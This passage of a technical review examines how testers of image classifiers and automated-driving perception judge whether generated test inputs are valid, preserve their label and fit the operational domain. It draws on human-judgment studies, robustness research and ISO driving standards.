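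Weiss and colleagues also compared programs that warn when a network is likely to be wrong. One used the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. It separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 97%, but reached only 79% on pictures of clothing fed to the digit classifier. Another used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and scored 62% on ambiguous digits and almost 100% on clothing. The training data included ambiguous digits, so the autoencoder could be expected to reconstruct them well. Even so, the results support treating ambiguity and invalidity as separate properties, since a program that detects one can miss the other.

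### Putting the question to people

Riccio and Tonella measured recognition with a forced choice. For MNIST, a worker saw an image and picked one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit". The last option lets the worker reject an image, which the network cannot do. They admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on the crowdsourcing platform. They also included an image with an obvious answer in every survey as an attention check, and rejected the responses of anyone who got it wrong. Two people judged each image, for a total of 110 surveys and 220 workers.

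Workers did not rate their confidence, so a hesitant answer counted the same as an immediate one. The list of answers can also influence their judgement. On ImageNet, a worker puzzled by a red and yellow blob might choose "pizza" because it was listed. Maryam and colleagues, in their 2024 benchmark, made the expected answer less conspicuous by using a longer list for ImageNet: the expected class, the eight classes that the network most often predicted, another object, or no object.

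Other studies ask judges about only one class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two judges saw each generated image with its original class and answered yes or no to "Is this image a valid example of this class?" With the generator in its unrestricted setting, 11 of 25 digits passed. The question combines recognition with label preservation, so the 14 that failed may have been scribbles or recognisable digits of another class.

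*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) reports a better design for ambiguous images, in which judges chose the original class, the network's answer, both or neither. "Both" can mean that either label is acceptable, but for a photograph it can also mean that two objects are in the frame. Seven people judged 699 images, about 100 each, which suggests that each image had only one judge and that agreement between judges could not be measured.

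When several people judge the same image, researchers often report kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the judges answered independently. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of the images. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Raw agreement is therefore easy to overrate when nearly every image is valid.

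The HyNeA study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, and got 0.336 from two groups of 11 and 9 people. This is "fair" agreement by a common rule of thumb. The judges could answer "Unsure" but did so for only 2.5% of HyNeA's images and 7.5% of the others. If the kappa covers that question, people often gave definite answers that contradicted each other, so one person's definite answer would be a poor predictor of another's.

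### The images that divide the judges

Riccio and Tonella discarded an image when one judge accepted it and the other rejected it. This removed 134 of their 500 SVHN images and 10 of the 20 that SINVAD made for ImageNet. The discarded images include the borderline cases, where a definition of recognisability is most needed.

Let p be the share of people who would accept a given image. Two randomly chosen judges both accept it with probability p², both reject it with probability (1 − p)², and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the image is discarded. If p is 0.5, the image has a 25% chance of counting as valid, a 25% chance of counting as invalid, and a 50% chance of being discarded. If p is 0.9, the judges still disagree 18% of the time, so the discarded images also include quite readable ones on which one judge made a mistake.

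Discarding disputed images also exaggerates the majority view. If 70% of people would accept each image in a set, 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the remaining images would count as valid. For SINVAD on ImageNet, six of the ten remaining images were valid, which gives the published 60%. The share among all 20 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how one classifies the ten disputed images.

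Maryam and colleagues followed a similar procedure with 364 people for their 2024 benchmark, but they kept disputed images in the total without counting them as valid. For example, 73 valid digits out of 99 gave a validity rate of 74%. DLFuzz's score on SVHN in Riccio and Tonella's experiment would fall from 96% (70 of 73) to 70% (70 of 100) under that rule. Readers can't compare validity rates from the two papers without recalculating them by the same rule.

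Two workers counted as agreeing if both judged the image valid, even if they chose different classes. If one saw a 4 and the other a 9, the image counted as valid because both had picked a digit, although neither may have been sure. The measurement therefore accepts ambiguous digits more readily than the written definition does.

These choices also affect automated validators. Maryam and colleagues built DEEPNAQQAL by training networks to reproduce the human verdicts, again leaving out the disputed images. Its accuracy is therefore known only for images on which two people agreed. With more judges per image, researchers could keep the disputed images and report the share of people who accepted each one.

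### Snow on a power line

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, asked their judges a different question, which was whether the change made to a picture was acceptable. They worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose networks detect faults in power equipment, such as cracked insulators. The company had pictures from South Korea and wanted to test its system for Canadian weather. A diffusion model that follows written editing instructions added rain, fog or snow at three strengths to 847 photographs, making nine new versions of each. The judges saw every altered picture beside its original.

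Validity here depends on both the original image and the generated one. Suppose the model adds snow to a photograph of a cracked insulator and also smooths away the crack. The result is a clear, convincing picture of undamaged equipment in winter. It is invalid only because the original showed a crack, and the same picture would be acceptable if the original had shown an undamaged insulator.

Two labellers did the first round after about three hours of training. Their kappa was 0.69, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% of images on which they disagreed. The labellers could spot missing structures, heavy distortion and invented objects, but they didn't know enough about power equipment to tell whether a defect had survived the edit, the same problem laypeople have with chest X-rays. The company's experts therefore reviewed every image that the labellers had passed. In the end, 54%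 of the remaining pairs were valid.

Two of the rejected snow scenes failed for different reasons. In one, a white-out hid so much that even an expert couldn't have checked the equipment by eye. This is a failure of recognition, though white-outs also happen in real winters. The other had nonsensical snowflakes added to it, which is a failure of realism and need not hide the equipment. Both were labelled only as "invalid" in the data, so a program trained on those labels can reject an image but can't identify which problem the image has.

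HiL-TV, the program that Ghobari and colleagues trained, uses 13 measures, most of which compare the altered picture with the original. Some work on pixels, such as the mean squared difference, and others on features that a pretrained network extracts. People first label a portion of the pairs, and a conventional classifier learns to predict their labels from the 13 measures. The classifier then labels the remaining pairs on which its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. A person labels a random batch of the uncertain pairs, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats until every pair is labelled.

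HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy across two datasets, in runs where people labelled a quarter, half or three quarters of the pairs. The second dataset paired small CIFAR-10 photographs with copies altered by changes such as frost or different brightness. People had at most 200 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed a car, and a pair was valid if both pictures got the same answer. The 97% therefore averages over two different standards, because this one tests label preservation under time pressure. Accepting every pair as valid would have been 54% accurate on the power lines and 81% on the cars.

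The cars also needed more human labelling than the power lines. For the power lines, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. For the cars, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same accuracies. These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which automatically count as correct. At 99% accuracy on the cars, the program labelled only the remaining 17.9% of pairs, and it got about one in 18 of those wrong.

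The researchers also checked how closely each measure followed the human verdicts. On the power-line images, the similarity of extracted features had a correlation of 0.78 with validity. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, the kind of score that DAIV and SelfOracle use, had a correlation of 0.02. Ghobari and colleagues attribute this low correlation mainly to the autoencoder's architecture, which they had not tuned to these images. But reconstruction error is also the only one of the 13 measures computed without the original photograph, which is needed to detect that a crack has disappeared.

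## Still carrying the expected label

An edit that smooths the crack out of a photographed insulator fails to preserve the label. Label preservation is a relation between two inputs, the seed x and the generated input x′, and it holds when

O(x′) = O(x)

where O gives the correct label of an input. A well-drawn 3 preserves the label if the generator made it from another 3, but not if it started from a 5. A density model or a human reader can judge the 3 by itself, but nobody can judge label preservation without knowing the seed.

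*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extends O with a value, ⊥, for inputs that people cannot label. A 5 altered into a scribble gets ⊥, so the alteration does not preserve the label either. In some tasks, O is determined by a fact outside the input, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

### What a recorded failure can mean

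A generator records a failure when N(x′) ≠ O(x), where N(x′) is the network's answer. A true misclassification requires N(x′) ≠ O(x′). The two conditions coincide if the generated input has kept its label. Otherwise they can differ in either direction, as these cases with a 5 as the seed show:

| The image now shows | Network's answer | Generator records | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | pass | correct answer |
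| 5 | 3 | failure | true misclassification |
| 3 | 3 | failure | false alarm |
| 3 | 8 | failure | true misclassification of a 3, logged as an error on a 5 |
| 3 | 5 | pass | missed failure |
| no digit | 5 | pass | no correct answer exists |
| no digit | any other digit | failure | no correct answer exists |

A false alarm wastes a developer's time and can also harm the network. Developers often add failed tests to the training data, and this image would be added with the label 5, which would teach the network to misread a 3 it had read correctly.

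When an image of a 5 has become a 3 and the network answers 8, the failure count is right by luck. The log is still wrong, because it records the error as a 5 mistaken for an 8. A developer looking for the cause would study how the network handles 5s, and retraining on the image with its original label, 5, would do the same damage as retraining on a false alarm.

Missed failures are the hardest to find. The search that Maryam and colleagues use keeps the images in which the expected label has the smallest lead. Suppose an image with the expected label 5 has become a 3, but the network still gives 0.90 to 5 and 0.05 to 3. The expected label leads by 0.85, so the search drops the image. A tester who has people check every recorded failure can remove the false alarms, but won't see this image because it was never recorded as a failure.

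The table leaves out ambiguous images, which have more than one acceptable answer.

### Small changes that change the digit

Many tools try to preserve the label by keeping x′ close to x. To examine when this works, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that moves an image into another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a label other than O(x) and ⊥ }

A distance limit below ε*(x) guarantees that the image does not become another digit, though it could still become unreadable. But ε*(x) varies from seed to seed, and computing it requires O.

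Changes of the same Euclidean distance can also have very different effects on an image. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. If each of those pixels goes from black to white or back, the distance between the two images is √20, or about 4.5. Changing every pixel by 0.16 produces about the same distance (√784 × 0.16 ≈ 4.5) but leaves a slightly lighter or darker 3. They also show a photograph of a goldfinch in which one change replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same Euclidean size is imperceptible.

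An ideal distance measure would, for example, place every 5 closer to all other 5s than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest of ten labelled examples, one for each digit.

The researchers then measured how often a limited change to an image could alter what people saw. For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program looked for the closest training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and made the test image more like it. In one version, the program changed as few pixels as possible, and successful images differed from their originals in about 26 pixels on average. In another, it could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a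 pixel editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

| Permitted change | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, any amount | 55% | – |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

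Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the program searched poorly and that a limit of 0.4 leaves room to change nearly any digit. These percentages show that staying within the limit does not guarantee that a digit keeps its label. They do not predict how often an ordinary generator changes a label, because the researchers were trying to change it. An ordinary generator, too, is pushed somewhat toward changing labels, because turning one digit into another changes an accurate network's answer.

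The same images reveal failures that a generator would miss. Tramèr and colleagues tested them on a published network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, its answer would match the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label for 96 of the program's 100 images at that limit, so a generator would have recorded four failures. Measured against the labels that people gave, however, its accuracy was 63% on those images and 12% on the images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the seed's label even for some altered images where that label is no longer right.

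Tramèr and colleagues call a network too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct label doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Developers reduce sensitivity by training a network to give the seed's label to every image within some distance of the seed, but this training made invariance worse. On images where changing a few pixels had turned one digit into another, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 80% of the time, while those of five networks built to resist small changes matched 27% to 58% of the time. Training against larger changes lowered the match rate further. All six networks were 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so the usual accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

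One likely reason is that MNIST digits are too uniform. The number of bright pixels should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it works fairly well. Small changes to each pixel barely affect this number, so a network that relies on it looks robust. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

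Tight limits do not remove the need for human checks either. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the program required a structural similarity of 0.95 between each test and its starting image, where 1 means identical. Judges still accepted only 44% to 80% of the MNIST tests and 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 tests, depending on the generator's settings. The starting images were themselves generated, so a test could closely match a starting image that was already bad.

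### Limiting the kind of change

A tester can also restrict which features change. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) call a feature irrelevant to a task if changing that feature alone never changes the label, and relevant otherwise. For a program that detects glasses, the frames are relevant, but eyebrows and skin colour are not.

The tool Detect alters one feature of a generated face at a time and looks for features that strongly affect the network's output. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then judges whether each of these features matters to the task. If altering an irrelevant feature changes the network's raw score by more than a set threshold, Detect reports a fault. When Detect alters a relevant feature, the vision-language model labels the new image, so the tool doesn't have to reuse the seed's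 label.

This replaces one assumption with two others: that the vision-language model is right, and that the generator can change one feature without altering the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the generator doesn't isolate features perfectly, since adding glasses can also alter the shading or the shape of an eyebrow. Their definition also covers every pair of inputs, however extreme, so a tester still has to decide how much change to allow. For example, brightness doesn't affect whether a photograph shows a car until the photograph is completely black.

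### How much frost is too much

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set that limit by experiment. They hold that a change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either. They needed a common scale for different kinds of change because an image filter's setting is a poor measure of its effect. For example, brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but can make it disappear in a pale one.

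Their scale uses two existing measures of image quality, which compare an altered picture with its original. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite if the change is too faint to see. VIF (visual information fidelity) is 1 if the altered picture is as good as the original, lower if it is worse and higher if it is better. The visual change is

Δv = 0 if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1, and Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

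In the experiment, Hu and colleagues applied eight transformations to ImageNet photographs: frost, blur, noise, compression, a brightness change, a contrast change and two kinds of colour change. They sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each transformation. About 2,000 people took part, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds and choosing between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. A smaller experiment repeated four of the transformations on CIFAR-10.

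They used the answers to derive two requirements for a network. Correctness preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals, for Δv up to a limit t_c. Checking it requires true labels. Prediction preservation compares the network's prediction for an altered picture with its prediction for the original. For Δv up to a limit t_p, the share of unchanged predictions must be no lower than for pictures that have barely changed. A tester can check this on unlabelled photographs, but a network can pass even if it labels a car as a boat both before and after the frost is added.

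A small example in the paper shows that a network can preserve correctness without preserving its predictions. The network labels three photographs and two brightness-adjusted versions of each. It is right on a third of the originals and a third of the altered pictures, but it labels one of the six altered pictures differently from its original, and both labels are wrong.

To estimate a limit, Hu and colleagues sorted the picture pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and calculated how well people did in each. They smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where performance fell significantly below the baseline. For frost on ImageNet photographs, the limits were t_c = 0.84 and t_p = 0.91. On the small, blurry CIFAR-10 pictures, both were 0.61, so a limit applies only to pictures like those in the experiment.

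The frost limit for predictions is higher than the one for accuracy, which is odd because, in a choice between two answers, accuracy on the same pictures can't fall unless some answers change. The two tests use different baselines, which may explain this. For changes in contrast, the order was reversed, with t_c = 0.77 and t_p = 0.28. People's answers probably began to shift early, but new correct answers roughly offset new mistakes.

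A limit of this kind describes the average over many pictures and says much less about any one of them. Suppose an interval contains 100 pictures with five answers each, and people are right 95% of the time on the originals. In three of the pictures, frost hides the car completely, so people guess. Overall accuracy falls to

0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 50% = 93.65%

With 500 answers, a drop must be at least about 1.6 percentage points to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. This drop of 1.35 points would not be significant, so all three ruined pictures would count as fair tests. A smaller experiment tends to give a more generous limit because a real decline must be larger to be significant.

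The average can also exclude good tests. One blurred photograph in the paper has a visual change of 0.985, just over the blur limit of 0.98, yet Hu and colleagues say people easily recognise the car in it. The short viewing time can exclude good tests too, since some people who miss a car in 200 milliseconds would find it in two seconds.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence. The ImageNet networks lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy, so little that a few pictures with no visible car could account for much of it. On CIFAR-10, the worst network lost eight percentage points when the contrast was changed, which is much harder to attribute to such pictures.

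### When the answer is a number

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, and the correct angle for two slightly different views is rarely identical to the last decimal. "Same label" therefore becomes a tolerance:

|O(x′) − O(x)| ≤ δ

The test records a failure when the network's answer for x′ differs from the seed's angle by more than τ. Since the correct angle for x′ may differ from the seed's by up to δ, a recorded failure guarantees a real error of more than τ − δ. With τ = 5° and δ = 2°, that is more than 3°. If δ is as large as τ, an answer that is almost exactly right can be recorded as a failure.

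Tolerances also add up when a generator repeatedly alters its own outputs. If each round may shift the correct angle by 2°, ten rounds can shift it by 20°. Exact labels don't have this problem, because if every round keeps the image a 5, it is still a 5 after ten rounds.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three steering networks on road images that they had blurred, rotated, shifted or covered with artificial rain and fog, among other changes. They accepted an answer if

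(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the human-labelled angle for the original image and θ_t is the network's answer for the altered one. MSE is the network's own mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number that the tester picks.

This rule allows a less accurate network larger errors. Tian and colleagues measured angles in units of 25°, the car's maximum. With λ = 5, a network with an MSE of 0.06 may be off by √0.3 units, or about 14°. One with an MSE of 0.10 may be off by about 18°. The same error can therefore count as a failure for the better network and a pass for the worse one, which makes their failure counts hard to compare.

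The choice of λ also largely determines how many failures the tool reports. At one setting of the tool's other threshold, the reports behaved as follows:

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

Tian and colleagues recognised that some changes to an image alter the correct steering angle. After a 30° rotation, for example, nobody can tell what the car should do without looking at the picture. For the simple changes, they therefore kept only the settings at which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This excludes rotations that alter the correct angle, but it uses the network's behaviour to decide whether the label has changed. If a harmless change in brightness caused large errors on most images, the filter would discard that change and hide the fault.

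The researchers inspected the 6,339 failures reported at λ = 5 and found 130 false positives, or about 2%, though they describe this inspection as subjective. Most of the reports (4,112) came from a single network in fog. Whether fog preserves the label depends on which output the tester is checking. A driver entering fog would hold the same line but slow down, so the original label is still reasonable for steering angle but not for speed.

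### From recorded failures to sound ones

People can count how many of an image classifier's recorded failures kept their label. Riccio and Tonella had done this for older tools, and Maryam and colleagues extended the comparison to three kinds of generative model on five tasks. They tested variational autoencoders (VAEs), diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images while a second learns to detect them as fake. Each generator received 100 starting points.

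The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes. Each cell shows the recorded failures, then those that both judges found valid, then the valid ones that also kept the expected label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
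| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Of the 1,104 recorded failures, 687 were valid images, and 363 of those kept their label. About a third of the recorded failures therefore met both standards. Checking validity alone would have left 324 images with the wrong expected label. Some of these are false alarms and others are real errors on a different class, but the published counts do not separate them.

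Counting only sound failures can reverse the ranking of generators. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the diffusion model produced the most recorded failures (95) but the fewest sound ones (4), so a developer who chose a generator by raw failure count would have picked the worst one for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced the most of both.

Making the initial step one-tenth the size raised the share of recorded failures that were sound only from 33% to 38% (271 of 715). The step size does not limit the total change, because the search doubles the step whenever progress stalls.

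Some expected labels may be wrong before the search alters anything. The VAE starts from real test images that people have labelled, but the GAN and the diffusion model generate their own seeds from a requested class, and the program accepts a seed if the classifier under test assigns it that class. If the model draws a poor pizza that the classifier still labels "pizza", the expected label is already doubtful. Comparing the classifier's output for x′ with "pizza" could then be unfair even if x and x′ have the same correct label.

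*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* measures label preservation with presence ratings, separately from realism and ambiguity. Its generator, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network until the classifier predicts a chosen wrong class, with a penalty for drifting from the starting image. The paper compares HyNeA with GIFTbench, a diffusion-based search from Maryam's group, and with Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two classes.

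On ImageNet, HyNeA and GIFTbench made the classifier change its answer every time, and Mimicry did so in 82% to 95% of cases. The presence ratings differed more, at 79% for HyNeA, 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. Mimicry's low rating is unsurprising because it blends classes, and a hen blended with a shark looks less like a hen.

The evidence for GIFTbench is thin because its 46% comes from only four images, compared with 20 for each of the others. It could produce only two of the ten classes, and each of the two surveys showed one image per class. A "no" also doesn't show whether the hen had become a shark or a blur. The classifier's new answer can be compared with a correct label only if the hen had become a shark.

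The study also tested HyNeA on a network that detects facial attributes such as eyeglasses, and HyNeA again changed the network's output every time. The study did not have people check those faces. According to the paper, HyNeA can make an attribute appear or disappear. If it has removed the glasses from a face, the network is correct to stop detecting them.

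## Relevant to the conditions of use

The operational relevance of a generated image depends on the network's intended use as well as on the image itself. Suppose a network checks faces for glasses in a passport booth, and the generator produces a portrait of a man in profile by candlelight. His glasses are clearly visible, so the label is still correct, but the network will never receive such a picture in use because the booth's lamp is always on and its software requires people to face the camera. The same portrait would be a fair test for a phone app that sorts holiday pictures.

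Developers describe the conditions of use in two ways. An operational design domain is a set of conditions, such as motorways in daylight without snow, and any condition is either inside or outside it. An operational profile is a probability distribution over what occurs in use, such as clear daylight 80% of the time and fog 1% of the time. A tester can use the domain to decide which tests to admit and the profile to decide how much weight to give each one.

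### Every condition covered, and the wrong failure rate

Suppose the domain of a sign-reading network contains four conditions, and a tester photographs 200 signs in each.

| Condition | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Rain | 12% | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Night | 7% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Fog | 1% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The tests cover the whole domain, and the network fails 56 of 800, or 7%. But a quarter of the tests are foggy, and fog makes up only a hundredth of the use. The expected failure rate in use is

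Σ π_c f_c = 0.80 × 1% + 0.12 × 4% + 0.07 × 3% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.69%

where π_c is the share of use that condition c takes up and f_c is the failure rate in that condition. The raw figure is about four times too high. Weighting each test by π_c / s_c, where s_c is the condition's share of the tests, gives the same result: a clear-day photograph counts 3.2 times and a foggy one 0.04 times. If the owner moves the system to a coast with 60% clear days, 12% rain, 8% night and 20% fog, the same 800 tests give 5.32%, and nobody has to take another photograph.

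The corrected figure of 1.69% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. About 90% of the variance comes from the clear-day tests, because their failure rate is estimated from only two failures in 200 and receives most of the weight in the average. Photographing more signs on clear days would therefore be the best way to make the overall failure rate more precise, although the fog failures are more useful to a developer who wants to improve the network. The average also doesn't show that the system misreads one in five signs in fog, which may be unacceptable however rare fog is.

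Reweighting can't make up for a condition missing from the tests, because s_c is then zero. It also requires the tests within each condition to be an ordinary sample of that condition, and most generated failures are not. If a generator alters foggy photographs until the network misclassifies them, nearly all of its foggy outputs will be failures, and f_c will measure how well the search works. A profile can still help a developer decide which of those failures to fix first.

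### Writing the domain down

Driving has the most developed rules for stating a domain. SAE International (2021), whose J3016 document supplies the industry's vocabulary, defines a domain as the operating conditions a driving automation system is designed for, including limits on weather, place, time of day and traffic. One example is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

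*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives a format for stating a system's conditions of use. It sorts them into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself), and divides each into finer attributes. A developer who lists an attribute includes everything beneath it unless the statement excludes it. Listing "rainfall" therefore includes heavy rain, so a developer whose system can handle only light rain needs to state a limit, such as the standard's example of less than 2.5 mm per hour. Limits can also depend on other conditions. For example, the top speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

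This precision is difficult to match with generated images. An image editor can add "rain" at three strengths, as in the power-line study, but none has a known rate in millimetres per hour. A tester would have to compare the edited images with photographs taken beside a rain gauge to know which are inside the domain.

A boundary can also involve time. ISO 34503 allows a developer to include heavy rain in the conditions of use for up to two minutes. In another of SAE International's examples, a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch of faded ones and prompts the human to take over only when a longer stretch follows. The two stretches could look identical in a single frame, so a tool that generates still pictures can't establish whether a pictured scene is inside the boundary.

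Inputs from outside the design domain can also be fair tests. ISO distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will drive and may include some that its developers did not design for. It asks for tests inside the design domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should, for example, not switch on its automated mode. A snowstorm is therefore a fair test of a vehicle designed for dry roads, but the correct response is not to drive. A sign classifier tested on its own cannot respond this way because it must always name a sign.

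### What the standards ask of the data

ISO 34503 requires developers to check how much of the domain their test scenarios cover. That check would not reveal the error in the fog example, where the scenarios covered the whole domain but in the wrong proportions.

A network that misreads a sign in fog has no broken part, so rules about faulty components don't cover this error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which arise when a specification overlooks a situation or a component performs too poorly in it. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that the standard requires training and test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

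ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Its chapter on data includes the safety analysis of datasets and the requirements they should meet. This edition and the published edition of ISO 21448 are current as of late 2026, though ISO had a revision of ISO 21448 at the working-draft stage in July.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the newer document to a camera that detects stop signs. He describes the possible inputs in two ways. The semantic input space is the operating environment, written as an ISO 34503 domain. The syntactic input space is the form in which the data arrive, such as the size and resolution of the images. A generated image could therefore show an ordinary street and still be irrelevant because the vehicle's camera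 doesn't produce images in that form.

Hawkins's example also shows when a developer needs a profile as well as a domain. The safety analysis starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. To turn that into a permitted probability of missing any one sign, the developer has to know how many signs the vehicle will encounter. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles, the system could miss 5% of the signs on a route with 20 in that distance but only 0.2% on a route with 500, and both routes could be in the same domain.

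The analysis leads to a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers that distance in four seconds and records 120 frames at 30 frames per second, so the network may miss the sign in six of them. Finding one misread frame therefore doesn't show that the network breaks the requirement. If the 95% is an average over all frames, a network could also meet it while missing one sign in twenty completely. Tests on separate frames can't distinguish a sign missed in a few frames from one missed in all of them, although only the latter is likely to cause an accident.

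### Trams in the data, fog on the line

Training data are rarely a fair sample of use, so a tester usually cannot take the training distribution as the profile. One reason is that people collect data where it is convenient. Conditions that are rare or unpleasant to photograph may appear a few times or not at all. The company in the power-line study, for example, had no pictures of the Canadian weather it needed to test for.

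Training data also contain conditions that the system will never meet. RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 images, shows views from the front of trains and trams. A developer could use it to train a system for mainline trains, which don't run down the middle of a street. A density model fitted to these images would rate a tram stop as likely and a foggy main line as unlikely, and both ratings would be misleading for this system.

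Sahu and Carlan treat the missing fog as a defect in its own right. They borrow from defect-based testing, in which developers list recurring kinds of software mistakes, such as division by zero, and look for tests that would expose each kind. They add a machine learning defect to that list, namely data that are "out of distribution (but within the Operational Design Domain)". Under this view, an unfamiliar input is a reason to extend the data if the system is supposed to handle it.

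Their method begins with a measure of the dataset's quality and a target value for it. If the dataset falls short, the developer adds images and checks whether they lower the network's score, which would mean they exposed a weakness. The developer can then repeat the cycle with another measure. One measure is 2-projection coverage, the share of possible label pairs that occur together in at least one image. Missing combinations found this way can be unlikely in real life (the paper's example is sun with snow and a rainbow), so someone has to filter them by likelihood.

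Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that marks which pixels in an image belong to the railway track. The data covered 712 of 714 pairs. But the hand-chosen weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog did not lower the coverage. When the researchers added artificial fog to all the test images, the network's mean intersection over union (the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by their combined area) fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

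High coverage thus meant only that the data contained nearly everything on the list. Sahu and Carlan also point out that one image is enough to cover a combination, and they suggest checking the proportions separately. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because it comes from one kind of synthetic fog, and the paper reports no check on whether a person could still see the track through it.

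In a second experiment, a network that recognised stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original test data and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. When they altered images to produce combinations of neuron activity that the test data had not produced, the network missed 98.33% of the signs. These images lowered the score by far the most of any in the paper, but the researchers chose them for what happened inside the network, and nothing shows that such images would occur on any road. The snow images at least represent a condition the network had to handle, since its domain included all weather. A fall in the score is useful evidence only if the images have passed a separate check of relevance.

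Sahu and Carlan then added a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar neuron activity. In the snowy images it let through, 7.9% of signs were missed. They don't report how many it rejected, which matters because snow can't really count as part of a vehicle's domain if the vehicle has to reject most snowy images.

### Starting from common images

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, start from a similar complaint, that testers spend their budget on failures that will hardly ever occur in operation. Their method, HDA, divides the question of how likely an image is into two levels:

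p(x) = ∫ p_l(x | x ∈ η_z) p_g(x ∈ η_z) dz

Here z is a short list of high-level features and η_z is the region of images that share them. The global distribution p_g describes how common each combination of features is, and the local distribution p_l describes which images with a given combination look natural.

Huang and colleagues estimate the density at the global level by averaging the distributions of codes that a variational autoencoder produces for the training images. They then multiply the density at each available test image by a prediction of how easily a small change to the image would change the network's answer, and use the images with the highest products as seeds. To make this prediction without running tests, they use the distance between the network's output for the image and its nearest output for an image with another label. Across five datasets, this distance correlated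 with measured robustness at between 0.56 and 0.79 in absolute value.

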